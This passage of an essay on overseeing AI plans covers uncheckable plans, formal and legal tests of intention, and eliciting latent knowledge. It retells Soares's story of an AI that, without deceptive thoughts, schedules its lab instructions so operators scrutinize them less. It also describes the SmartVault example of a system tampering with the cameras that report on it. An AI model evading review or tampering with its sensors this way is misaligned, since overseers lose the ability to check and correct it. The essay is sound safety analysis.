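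If Soares is right, it is misleading to say that a plan is dangerous no matter who wrote it. A plan that consists largely of "run this system and do what it recommends" has no fixed contents for an overseer to assess, so she is being asked to approve the system itself. What the system is trying to do then matters a great deal, and a criterion based on consequences is hard to apply until the system starts making recommendations.

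### Cancer, chess and theorems

In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky complained that optimists about AI keep their descriptions abstract. They imagine their system handing over recipes for advanced nanotechnology when asked how powerful it is, but giving a mathematician a hint when asked how safe it is. He preferred to describe a superintelligence that builds tiny machines by sending megabytes of instructions to small manipulators, which lay trillions of atoms in place. He said this would obviously be useful, but "no human could possibly check what all those instructions were supposed to do."

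Shah agreed that systems capable of high-impact plans were coming and that they were a major thing to fear. But he thought that keeping people in the loop would raise the level of intelligence at which things go fatally wrong, because a plan that people carry out can cause extinction only if it is too complicated for them to notice where it is leading. He thought there was a decent chance that such measures would hold up for as long as people needed them, and a decent chance that systems would end up with good enough goals without much effort. He also expected people to coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest projects. Shah expected AI systems to move gradually from shallow rules of thumb to deeper planning, which would give overseers more warning than the sharper break he thought Yudkowsky expected.

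Ngo replied to Raemon's dialogue by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks. His list starts with beating a grandmaster at chess, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and proving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous conjecture about prime numbers), and ends with founding a billion-dollar company, taking over the United States and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure each time. It clearly fails for chess, since people have built chess programs that win without acquiring anyone's resources, and Ngo guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis too. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy, and asked why curing cancer should be more like that than like winning at chess.

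Another user, DaemonicSigil, guessed that the danger depends on how hard the task is and how much it involves the outside world. Ngo accepted that but asked why the line should fall at one level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz said chess programs are safe because their designers can fully describe the space they search. A general-purpose AI told to be the best at chess might eventually acquire resources or get rid of its opponents. Ngo agreed, but he was asking about the *first* system able to do each task, and he hoped it would be much better at science than at taking over the world. Humans evolved to be good at getting their way with other humans, and he saw no reason a system with a different history would have to be.

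Yudkowsky had already conceded part of this to Ngo. If proving one theorem slightly beyond human reach would somehow save the world, he thought a fairly shallow system that had memorized a huge number of patterns might be able to prove it. But he doubted that such a system could help much with anything as broad as AI alignment. He compared the problem to building a machine that can drive red cars but could never learn to drive blue ones.

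Garrett Baker's comment is the most useful one for an overseer. In his view, the easy cases are easy because people can check the outputs. A program that can only produce legal chess moves won't recommend drugging the other player. In mathematics, people can restrict the system to producing proofs, and a computer can check a formal proof line by line even if no person understands why it works. For tasks open to the outside world, Baker says, people can use only plans that are easy to verify without carrying them out. A cancer drug falls in between. Clinical trials test a drug without anyone having to understand it, but they involve giving it to people and may end before a slow side effect appears.

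Chess and theorems therefore show that not every powerful plan is dangerous. But somebody or something can check those plans, so these examples offer little reassurance about a plan that can't be checked.

### A system that misleads without a deceptive thought

Suppose an overseer can't check a plan but can check the planner's mind for signs of deception, or developers have trained the system so thoroughly that it can't think a deceptive thought. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2023) tells a story about why these safeguards might not be enough. He had been talking to researchers at large AI companies who seemed to think that training AI not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working.

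His AI is designing something like a bacterium with a diamond-like shell, as a step towards technology for enhancing human brains. It sends batches of instructions to a laboratory, where people carry out the experiments. Training penalized it for deceiving anyone, so it now has internal mechanisms that detect deceptive thoughts as they begin and stop them.

One day the AI prepares its longest batch of instructions yet. Part of the AI checks for problems by simplifying the proposal and looking for flaws in the simple version, a method that has recently worked well. This part finds that unusually long batches lead to delays at the laboratory, and that the delays grow faster than the length. Extrapolating, it estimates a more than 1 per cent chance that this batch will tie up the laboratory for 200 years.

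The delays actually happen because the operators read long batches carefully before deciding whether to use them, and often reject them. The AI doesn't know this because its developers kept rejected batches out of its memory so that it wouldn't learn to resist interruption. It can tell that something slows the laboratory down, but it has never seen that a rejection is harmless.

The AI can't think deceptive thoughts such as "How can I get this past the operators?" But it can still ask why the delays happen and how to avoid them. It finds that they get worse with a certain kind of novelty as well as with length, and that they vary with the style of the questions the operators ask on a given day. Then the investigation stalls, because the AI's next thoughts would be about operators reviewing its work. Another part of the AI, whose job is to keep things moving, restarts the investigation, and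 it stalls again.

So the AI tries another general-purpose technique, one it has used many times for strategy games and for sending data across computer networks. It translates the problem into an abstract network of points joined by weighted lines and looks for a solution there. Some of the points now stand for operators, and some of the weights stand for how carefully each operator checks the AI's output. The mechanisms that block deceptive thoughts have never encountered a network like this, so they aren't triggered. A brute-force search finds the answer, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send the batch after about a dozen much smaller requests. The operators will then be less likely to look at the batch closely.

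Afterwards the AI translates the solution back into ordinary terms to find out why it had got stuck. Everything translates perfectly, so a lack of knowledge can't have been the problem. The AI then looks more closely and discovers that it can't think about certain topics.

Soares calls the story "fanciful" and doesn't expect real systems to think like this. He uses it to argue that deceptiveness isn't a separate part of a mind that developers can remove. If misleading the operators would help the AI reach its goals, that is a fact about the world, and a system good at finding useful facts is liable to find it one way or another. Each step in the story is harmless and useful by itself, and training the AI not to look at problems from a new angle, for example, would cripple it. Soares sees two solutions, which are to build an AI whose goals really wouldn't benefit from deception, or to understand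 its thinking well enough to make sure it never combines these steps into deception. He thinks the second is much harder than the people he had spoken to seemed to believe. He also warns that good behavior from an immature system would be weak evidence, because such a system doesn't yet have many abstract ways of getting around its training.

This case is awkward for an overseer who is looking for bad intent. A search of the AI's mind for the thought "deceive the operators" would correctly find nothing. But the AI isn't trying to help the operators understand it, either. It wants to get the experiments done, and it has a trained aversion to certain thoughts. The story shows how an AI could have no intent to deceive its operators and still be far from trying to help them.

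### Would an endorsed wish to be honest be enough?

Several commenters made the same point. One thought the example was bound to go wrong because the AI applies all its intelligence to the bacterium and none to being honest. Its honesty is only a reflex, and a clever enough system will find a way around a reflex. If it also had a strong, explicit wish to act with integrity, and endorsed that wish on reflection, it would look for subtle ways its plans might mislead people and be glad to find them before they did any harm. It would also invent better ways to explain itself. In a separate discussion, someone similarly argued that a person with real integrity doesn't look for loopholes and doesn't want to.

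This would probably have changed how the story ends. An AI that wanted the operators to know what it was doing could have asked them why long batches take so long, and they would have told it. Even if it never suspected that the operators were the cause, it could have added a note to say that it was sending the batch on a particular weekday to avoid delays. Any operator who read the note would have understood it at once. (If the note was one of ten thousand, perhaps no one would have read it.)

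The commenter admitted that nobody knows how to give an AI such a wish, but sketched how punishment might produce one. A child who touches a hot stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it, and then the thought of *wanting* to touch it, which amounts to a preference about her own preferences. A skeptic replied that deception, unlike a stove, takes countless forms, so a system would have to reflect for some time on what its trained aversions had in common. Once it had worked that out, it might conclude that they were getting in the way of the bacterium and look for a way around them.

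Why should the bacterium win? The commenter thought the two wishes were on an equal footing, and gave an example of a mind that keeps both. Let *A* be the AI's success with the bacterium and *B* its success at being honest, and suppose that it tries to maximize

log *A* + log *B*

An AI could be built to maximize log *A* + log *B*, where one of the two quantities measures its honesty. If it has a fixed amount of effort to divide between them, and each grows in proportion to the effort it gets, the best split is half and half. Neglecting either one completely would be disastrous, because the logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero. Such an AI has no reason to get rid of its wish to be honest. If it maximized *A* + *B* instead, it would put all its effort into whichever gave the better return. The example proves that a stable balance is possible, but not that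 training would produce one.

The skeptic doubted it because honesty is unusually hard to define. "Build this bacterium" specifies a definite result, whereas "don't deceive anyone" rules out a huge and irregular set of behaviors. A commenter objected that poetry is hard to define too, and language models learned to write it. The skeptic answered that a model can be slightly wrong about what counts as a poem without hurting anyone, but a powerful system that is slightly wrong about what counts as deception could do great harm. The commenter conceded that punishing an AI for deception also punishes it for getting caught, and that the two lessons look identical by default.

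Even if the training works, an AI that sincerely endorses its own idea of helpfulness may be hard to correct. If told that it isn't being helpful, it might reply that it has thought about the matter and disagrees. The commenter accepted this, and said that the AI's wishes would have to include a wish to accept correction, which most wishes don't. That is close to Christiano's position in *Corrigibility* and has the same drawback. The better an AI's motives have to be for the argument to hold, the more an overseer has to establish about them, and finding no deceptive thoughts would establish only a small part of that.

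### From possible to likely

The commenter who asked for the probability of a fusion disaster didn't get one, and Soares doesn't give one for his story. His story is enough to refute the claim that an AI with no deceptive thoughts can't mislead anyone, but the detail that makes a story vivid usually makes it less likely. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about one in nine.

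Soares replies that a real AI's thoughts have to be organized in some way, and he expects any way of organizing them to have some weakness of its own. His story would then be one of many possible routes to disaster. If there were a hundred independent routes, each with a 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be 63 per cent. But nobody knows how many routes there are or how independent they are, and we can't find out by imagining another one.

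Measurements are more help, though early results are mixed. If Soares is right, systems should find more ways to mislead people as they get better at general reasoning. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), language models were more honest when they reasoned before answering. But *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) linked training in reasoning to a tendency for models to misrepresent things when it benefited them, although the evidence was only a correlation. Neither result is about a system that could run a laboratory. One finding in *Think Before You Lie* would worry Soares's operators. Automated raters that read the models' reasoning did no better than chance at predicting which ones would go on to recommend deception.

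## Foreseen but unintended harm in philosophy, law and formal models

In Wentworth's scenario, neither the inventor nor the AI wants anyone to build a bomb. Philosophers and lawyers draw their own distinctions when they judge people who cause harm without wanting to, and computer scientists have more recently expressed some of these distinctions mathematically. A much smaller invented case makes these approaches easier to follow.

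A factory owner asks an AI system to cut her costs. Plan A would save her $100,000 but has a 2 per cent chance of contaminating a village well. Plan B would save $60,000 and poses no risk to the well. The system predicts both the savings and the risk, but it ranks plans only by savings, so it chooses A.

Contamination is then a *foreseen but unintended harm*, one that the agent predicts but doesn't aim at, either as an end or as a means. The system predicts only that contamination is possible. Harming the village isn't one of its goals, and the contamination itself wouldn't save the factory any money.

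### The doctrine of double effect

Many people feel that it is worse to aim at a harm than to accept it as a side effect. The doctrine of double effect tries to make this feeling precise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued in the thirteenth century that a person may kill an attacker if he intends only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. Joseph Mangan's version of 1949 allows an action with a good and a bad effect if it meets four conditions:

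- the action is good in itself, or at least indifferent;
- the agent intends the good effect and not the bad one;
- the bad effect is not the means to the good one;
- there is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The usual example compares a terror bomber, who kills civilians to break the enemy's will, with a tactical bomber, who attacks a military target knowing that just as many civilians will die. The doctrine condemns terror bombing but may permit tactical bombing.

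Plan A has no trouble with the conditions about intention and means. Proportion is another matter. Suppose that a contaminated well would cost 5,000 to put right, and that the owner would have to pay all of it. On average, plan A is then worth

100 − 0.02 × 5,000 = 0

and plan B is worth 60. Choosing A puts the village at risk and leaves the owner worse off on average, so it fails the test of proportion however little the system wanted to harm anyone.

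The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the doctrine does not make a harm permissible just because nobody intended it. A doctor can't justify giving a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones by saying she only meant to relieve pain. The philosopher Michael Walzer argues that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce it. On his view, the system should at least have looked for a version of plan A that kept the factory's waste away from the well.

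So even a doctrine known for emphasizing intentions includes a test of consequences, and an overseer can't apply that test to a plan she can't check. She might establish that the system doesn't intend any bad effects, but she can't weigh effects she doesn't know about.

The doctrine can also lead people astray when they have the facts wrong. People often use it to defend giving dying patients opioids for pain, on the assumption that the drugs will hasten death. Palliative care specialists call this a myth, because opioids rarely hasten death when doctors give them properly. According to the encyclopedia, the false belief may lead doctors to leave patients in pain. Even doctors with excellent intentions can make this mistake, because they are weighing pain relief against a risk they overestimate.

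The best reason to know someone's intention is probably that we can better predict what they will do next. If the civilians escape to a shelter, the terror bomber has to find them, while the tactical bomber can be glad they got away. Similarly, a system that aimed to contaminate the well would look for a way around any safeguard the owner installed, but a system that aimed only to save money would leave the safeguard alone unless it cost money.

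Some critics, including the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, accept that intentions matter but deny that they determine which actions are permissible. They argue that a bad intention doesn't make an otherwise permissible action wrong, though it can show what was wrong with the agent's reasoning. An overseer has to judge both the plan and the system that proposed it. If Scanlon is right, the system's intentions should affect how far she trusts it with the next job, but they don't make plan A any better or worse for the village.

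### How narrowly can one describe an intention?

Applying double effect requires saying what an agent intends, which is hard. Chyrowicz (2023), in *Niebezpieczne związki*, credits Philippa Foot with raising the *problem of closeness*. Delaney's *Two Cheers for “Closeness”* describes this as the worry that what looks like an intended bad effect may turn out to be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a foreseen bad one.

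In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a terror bomber needs the enemy to believe that the civilians he bombs are dead. He could claim that he intends them only to *seem* dead until the war is over, and merely foresees that they will really be dead. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with it.

An AI system could produce the same excuse without dishonesty. Suppose it saves money by pumping waste into the ground next to the well. An interpretability tool might accurately report that the system's goal was to "get rid of the waste cheaply", but the owner would still need to know where the waste goes.

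Warren Quinn proposed a way around the problem. He asks whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something to further its purpose, rather than whether it intends the harm itself. The terror bomber does involve them, however he describes their deaths, because his plan depends on the civilians being there. Neither plan A nor the waste pump uses the villagers this way, since both would save just as much money if the village were empty. Quinn would therefore require less benefit to offset the harm than if the plan used the villagers.

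Quinn's distinction wrongly places some rescues among the acts that are harder to justify. A surgeon who performs a risky operation deliberately involves the patient in something that may kill him. Quinn can reply that he only demands a larger benefit for such acts, rather than forbidding them, and that saving a life is a large benefit. But then whether the operation is justified depends largely on the size of the benefit.

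People's judgments about intention may also depend on whether they approve of the action. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone brought about a result intentionally if they disapprove of it. In the encyclopedia's example, someone diverts a runaway trolley towards a workman. We tend to say he merely foresaw the workman's death if he did it to save five other people, but we are more tempted to say he intended it if he did it to save a rare wildflower. An overseer who is appalled by plan A might likewise be too quick to conclude that the system meant to poison the village.

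### Mental states in the law

The law has more than two categories. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) describes how the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, ranks four mental states. Some laws also impose *strict liability*, which requires no particular mental state. If a human manager had chosen plan A and contaminated the well, the categories would apply roughly as follows.

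| Category | What the court asks | A manager who fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Did she aim at the harm? | She wants to contaminate the well |
| Knowledge | Was she practically certain that it would happen? | She is practically certain that plan A will contaminate the well |
| Recklessness | Did she consciously take a substantial and unjustifiable risk? | She knows the risk but wants the savings |
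| Negligence | Should she have been aware of such a risk? | She thinks the well is safe, but a careful engineer would know better |
| Strict liability | Did she cause the harm? | She may have taken every precaution |

A manager with the system's information would be reckless at most, and a court might not regard a 2 per cent chance as substantial. American tort law, which covers claims for compensation, treats someone who knows that a result is "certain, or substantially certain" as if he had wanted it, according to a standard summary quoted by Ayres and Balkin (2024) in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. This removes the distinction between intending and foreseeing for side effects that are almost sure to happen, but it doesn't apply to a 2 per cent chance.

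Copying an AI system makes this awkward. If 300 factories use copies of the system and each copy chooses a plan like A, with the same independent risk, the chance that at least one of them contaminates a well is

1 − 0.98³⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%

Somebody looking at all 300 decisions could be practically certain of the harm, although no single decision comes anywhere near certainty.

Negligence matters more for an agent with false beliefs, because it depends on what the person should have known. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the burden of avoiding an accident with the probability of the accident times the loss. Here the burden of avoiding the risk to the well is the 40 in savings given up by choosing B, and the expected loss is 0.02 × 5,000, or 100. Since the burden is smaller than the expected loss, choosing A would be negligent by Hand's test, even for someone who sincerely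 thought it was safe, if she should have known about the risk.

People can't always protect themselves by staying ignorant, either. Just Security explains that prosecutors can sometimes prove a mental state through *willful blindness*, where a defendant deliberately avoids learning the facts that would make her conduct unlawful. This might apply to a manager who cancelled the groundwater test because she feared the result, or to a developer who never tested a system for a danger he suspected.

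Lawyers still have good reason to care about intention, as the law of attempts shows. If a man tips a bag of sugar into a well because he thinks it is poison, he harms nobody, but a court could convict him of attempted murder because he intended to kill. Recklessness alone is generally not enough for an attempt. An overseer would want to know if an AI system had tried and failed to do harm, and she couldn't learn that from the outcome alone.

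### A law of agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin of Yale Law School think that current AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do. If liability depended on intention, people might escape it by using AI. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this with *objective standards*, which don't depend on what the agent had in mind. They propose that the law presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. Where a law requires a person to have had a certain mental state, they would ask instead whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program acted reasonably. Higher standards would still apply where they already exist, so a company that uses AI to do the work of a trustee would owe its clients the same high level of care as a human trustee.

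Defamation shows why this might be useful. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to show "actual malice", which means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A language model may invent crimes and attribute them to a real person. Ayres and Balkin say it makes no sense to ask whether the model acted with malice. They would treat the model like a defectively designed product and ask whether its makers took reasonable care in choosing the training data, filtering the output and testing the model.

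Ayres and Balkin also explain why people often get the benefit of a subjective standard. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the defendant understood that his statements were threatening. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear that a court would misunderstand them. They argue that today's AI programs have no liberty to protect, so there is nothing to weigh against the harm to society.

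Under their proposal, the factory owner would be responsible for plan A without any inquiry into the system's motives. She couldn't reduce her duty of care by replacing a manager with an AI.

Gervais and Nay object to the premise that AI lacks intentions, which they call "metaphysical denial". They argue that legal intent has never been simply a matter of what went on in someone's mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had reasonably suggested he was serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds, of crimes that require intent. Gervais and Nay would therefore ask when the law should *treat* an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose.

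The two sides are closer than this suggests. Ayres and Balkin also want to ascribe intentions to AI, and Gervais and Nay also want people to bear the responsibility. Their disagreement matters more to an overseer, who wants to predict what a system will do. A court can use a legal fiction to decide who pays for the well, but to predict whether the system would work around a safeguard, the overseer needs evidence about its actual aims.

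A more practical objection is that a reasonable person may be unable to foresee what an AI agent will do. Developers might claim that a harm was unforeseeable because its exact causal path was new, complex or obscure. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that this reasoning misallocates responsibility. If courts accepted it, developers would have a better excuse when their agent's plan was harder to understand.

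Under strict liability, the owner would have to pay for a contaminated well even if no one could have predicted the contamination. This would give her a reason to investigate beforehand, but it wouldn't help her work out what to look for, and it would have little effect if the harm far exceeded what she could ever pay.

Other lawyers want to change the status of the AI itself. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that designers build agents to obey human laws, with legal duties that apply directly to the agents. Many of those laws depend on intention, so to obey them an agent might need a workable test of its own intentions. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose a legal fiction called operational agency, because AI systems act very independently but aren't legal persons. A project at the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law would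 create a new category of actor between persons and things.

### A mathematical test of intention

Computer scientists have tried to define intention precisely enough to test for it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from the idea that, roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had the action made no difference to that outcome.

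We can apply this to the well. If we hold contamination at plan B's level, A no longer poses any risk, and the system still prefers A because it saves 100 and B saves 60. So the system didn't choose A in order to contaminate the well. If we instead hold the savings at B's level, A also saves only 60 and the system has no reason to prefer it, which shows that it chose A for the savings.

The formal definition does the comparison the other way round, by giving the alternative the results of the chosen action. It assumes an agent that assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, and a *utility* (a number for how good it is) to each result. Write EU(*a*) for the average utility the agent expects from action *a*. Write EU(*b*; *O* ← *a*) for the average utility it expects from an alternative *b* if the variables in the set *O* take the values that *a* would have given them. The agent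 intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if there is a set *S* that contains *O* and meets two conditions:

1. EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*; *S* ← *a*) for at least one alternative *b*.
2. No smaller set contained in *S* meets condition 1.

In words, if the agent could get the results in *S* anyway, it would have no reason left to prefer *a*, and *S* includes nothing unnecessary. The person using the test chooses which alternatives to consider, and here the only alternative is plan B.

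If B posed A's risk to the well, the system would still value B at 60, so contamination fails condition 1 because 100 ≤ 60 is false. If B instead came with A's savings, the system would value it at 100, so savings pass because 100 ≤ 100 is true. Contamination and savings together would also pass, but condition 2 rules out that pair because the savings alone are enough to pass condition 1. The test therefore classifies the savings as intended and the contamination as unintended.

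Intending to *affect* something is different from intending a particular result. A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but she doesn't intend him to die, even if he does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add that an intended result must be the best of those the agent thinks possible.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found two faults in this addition. It can imply that an agent intends something it can't influence, and it can miss the result that was the agent's reason for acting. Their example is a recommendation algorithm whose goal is to keep people watching. The best result would be for the user to fall asleep with the app running, so the 2018 definition implies that the algorithm intends this, although it can't put anyone to sleep. The definition also implies that the algorithm doesn't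 intend the user to watch the addictive videos it recommends.

In their own definition, π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π′ is an alternative policy, and *U* is utility. The agent intentionally causes certain outcomes if they belong to a set *Y* such that

E[*U* under π] ≤ E[*U* under π′; *Y* ← π in *W*]

where E means the expected value and *W* is the set of circumstances in which *Y* takes the values it would have had under π. As before, neither *Y* nor *W* may contain anything unnecessary. The inclusion of *W* means that the algorithm can intend a user to watch when its recommendation makes the difference, without intending it when he has fallen asleep.

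In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, but not if he were certain to get the money anyway. Under their formal test, he therefore intends to collect the insurance but not to destroy the car. They point out that the test captures only *direct* intent. Lawyers also recognize *indirect* intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. An overseer who relied on the test would conclude that Bob didn't intend to destroy the car, but a court might disagree.

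The problem of closeness also arises in formal models. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent can divert a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it will hit a man and stop before it reaches five others. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model has one variable for hitting the man and another for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends to kill him. They say a single variable is appropriate if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. The model makes the disagreement exact, but someone still has to decide which events get separate variables. For an AI system, that person would need to know which events the system itself treats as separate.

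### Inferring intention from behavior

The definitions so far require knowledge of the agent's beliefs and goals, which an overseer may not have. Ward and colleagues also define *behavioral* intention. If *M* is the situation and Γ(*M*) is what the system does in it, the system intends *Y* when

Γ(*M*) ≠ Γ(*M*; *Y* ← π in *W*)

for a set *Y* with nothing unnecessary in it. In other words, the tester guarantees an outcome and watches whether the system changes its behavior.

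They applied this to an AI trained to play a video game in which it had to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When other researchers put the coin in front of the AI, it ignored the coin and kept going to the end, so getting the coin had not been a sufficient reason for its behavior. An AI trained with coins in many places did change course and passed the test.

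They also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told him to get emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew the aspirin. This is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to call for help.

Another result is hard to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, into English, but refused when the user mentioned that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Perhaps it didn't recognize the instructions until he named the explosive, in which case it taught him unintentionally. Or perhaps it already knew what they were, and the word "C-4" made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Both explanations fit the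 same behavior. Ward and colleagues prove that behavioral intention matches the agent's own intention if the system always responds to changes in the best possible way and changes its behavior only when it gains by doing so. They say it is unclear how well language models meet these conditions.

The factory owner could use this kind of test to find out whether a system's objective counts harm to the well. The owner could compare the savings-only system with two systems that count the full cost of contamination, one whose model includes the risk and one whose model wrongly leaves it out.

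| System | Its choice | If told that the well is safe under either plan | If told that A has a 2 per cent chance of contaminating the well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only savings | A | A | A |
| Counts everything and knows the risk | B | A | B |
| Counts everything but thinks there is no risk | A | A | B |

The well-informed system switches from B to A when the well is safe, which shows that it chose B to protect the well. The mistaken system is just as considerate, but it behaves exactly like the savings-only system until somebody mentions the risk. To tell those two apart, the owner has to think of the well. She might think of it by asking about every kind of harm she can imagine, but she would learn only what the system cares about, not which of those harms its plan will cause.

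### Honest reports about the well

Definitions of lying and deception often depend on intention too. Ward and colleagues say that intention underlies deception and that the traditional definition of lying includes an intention to deceive. Four of them had already worked on deception in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Some researchers define lying for language models without mentioning intention, because they thought the idea wasn't clear enough for such systems.

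Suppose the savings-only system reports, "Plan A saves 100 and plan B saves 60," and the owner assumes from this that both plans are safe. If the system left out the well because wells don't matter to it, it would have written the same report even if she had been certain to believe that anyway. It didn't intend to mislead her, so a definition of deception that requires intent wouldn't count the report as deceptive. If it left out the well to stop her from choosing B, it used her false belief as a means to get plan A approved, and the same report was deceptive.

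The mistaken system could also assure her that the well is safe, and it would believe what it said. A perfect lie detector would detect no lie, and the owner would be more likely to approve plan A than if the system had said nothing.

### When the system is wrong about the risk

Give the mistaken system the best possible motives. It wants what the owner wants, and it counts the 5,000 in full. Because it believes that the chance of contamination is zero, it values plan A at

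100 − 0 × 5,000 = 100

and chooses it over B. The real value is still 0.

Suppose interpretability researchers could read this system's goals and beliefs without error. They would find that it wants to serve the owner, would hate to contaminate the well, and believes plan A is safe. None of this would reveal the danger, which comes from the difference between what the system believes and what is true. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if it believes its decision can affect that outcome. A system that is certain the well is safe will therefore pass any test for an intention to contaminate it.

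Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have a separate measure that can do better. An agent's *blameworthiness* for an outcome depends on how much more likely its action made that outcome than some alternative would have. In the simplest case, where the alternatives are equally costly to carry out, the measure is

max(0, P(outcome if *a*) − P(outcome if *b*))

for whichever alternative *b* makes the difference largest. They don't insist on using the agent's own probabilities. A doctor may honestly believe that a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition because he was too lazy to read the warning that came with it. They would judge him by the probability he would have assigned if he had read it.

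The system's blameworthiness for contaminating the well is 0 by its own mistaken estimate and 0.02 by the correct one. The 0.02 doesn't reflect how bad contamination would be, since it would be the same if the harm were rated 5 instead of 5,000. Judging the system in hindsight, by whether the well stayed clean, would give yet another answer. More importantly, the 2 per cent estimate has to come from someone. The doctor's figure was in a leaflet, but when no one can check a plan, there may be no one who has estimated its risks.

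### Could a system that served the owner choose plan A?

If the system knew the risk and counted the owner's costs correctly, it would choose B. So a system that chooses A with accurate beliefs about the well must have left out some of her interests. A reliable check that it counted those interests in full would catch the savings-only system before it did any damage. This is the best argument for paying attention to intent in this case.

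But the system might have left something out because it misunderstood the operator. She asked it to cut costs and didn't mention the well, so it may have sincerely concluded that she wanted only savings. On the de dicto reading of "what the operator wants", it is still trying to do what she wants.

Nor does the mistake have to be as large as believing that the risk is zero. Let *p* be the system's estimate of the chance of contamination, and *c* its estimate of the cost to the owner. It will choose A whenever

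100 − *p* × *c* > 60

that is, whenever *p* × *c* is less than 40. The true figure is 100. If it has the cost right, it will choose A when it puts the chance below 0.8 per cent. If it has the chance right, it will choose A when it puts the cost below 2,000. Smaller errors can add up, too. A system that thought the chance was 1 per cent and the cost was 3,500 would get 35, and choose A.

There is also a case in which the system makes no mistake at all. Suppose that the owner would have to pay only 1,000 of the 5,000 and the villagers would bear the rest, and that she doesn't care what happens to them. For her, plan A is worth

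100 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 80

and plan B is still worth 60. A well-informed system that faithfully served her interests would choose A. Counting the villagers' losses as well, A is still worth 0. Nothing is wrong with the system's alignment to its operator, and no examination of its intentions would help the village. A law that made the owner pay the full 5,000 would help, because the same system would then choose B.

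## Asking the system what its plan will do

The factory owner could set aside her system's intentions and ask it whether plan A puts the well at risk. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study how to make the answers to such questions trustworthy when the overseer can't follow the plan herself. Researchers usually shorten the title to ELK and use it as a name for the problem of training a system to report what it knows about the world.

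A solution would let an overseer judge a plan by its consequences even if she couldn't understand its steps. She could ask the system what the plan would lead to and reject it if she didn't like the answer.

### The SmartVault

Their example is a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with a vast array of sensors and moving parts. Nobody knows how to operate all of it by hand, so an AI does it in four steps:

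1. A model called the *predictor* takes the camera's view so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out.
2. People look at predicted videos and say whether the result looks good. Another model learns to predict what they will say.
3. A search procedure goes through many action sequences and picks one whose predicted video should look good to people.
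4. The vault carries it out.

People can follow some of the action sequences, but many are so complicated that people can judge them only by the video. One sequence might keep the diamond safe, while another lets a thief take it and puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. If both produce the same video, nothing in the search favors the real defense. If the best real defense produces a good video 95 per cent of the time and the picture does so 99 per cent of the time, the search will choose the picture. This can happen even if no part of the vault wants to fool anyone.

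More cameras would help, and Christiano and colleagues favor adding them. But they think sufficiently sophisticated plans might get past any number of cameras, and they dislike the idea of people having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own security system. People could also refuse to build systems that choose plans this way, but such systems might work so well that somebody would use them anyway.

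The predictor seems to have information about the tampering, because it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show afterward without taking the tampering into account. The paper therefore adds a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions in ordinary language. People can ask it, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, they reject the sequence, even if the video looks good and they don't know how the tampering works.

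Christiano and his co-authors stress that these questions concern objective facts about the outside world, "rather than claims about what the AI is 'trying' to do". It is much easier to say what it means for a diamond to be in a room than what it means for a system to try to do something, as Christiano had already conceded. He was still interested in motives, and he and his co-authors expected that techniques for getting honest answers would also help with systems that behave well in training only because it serves some other goal.

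### Two reporters that pass the same test

The simplest way to train the reporter is to let a weak AI run the vault, so that people can tell what happened, and reward the reporter for giving the answers they would give. The reporter might then keep answering honestly when a stronger AI does things people can't follow. The paper considers this plausible at first sight, because the predictor has already worked out what is going on, and putting that into words may be the most natural way to answer questions.

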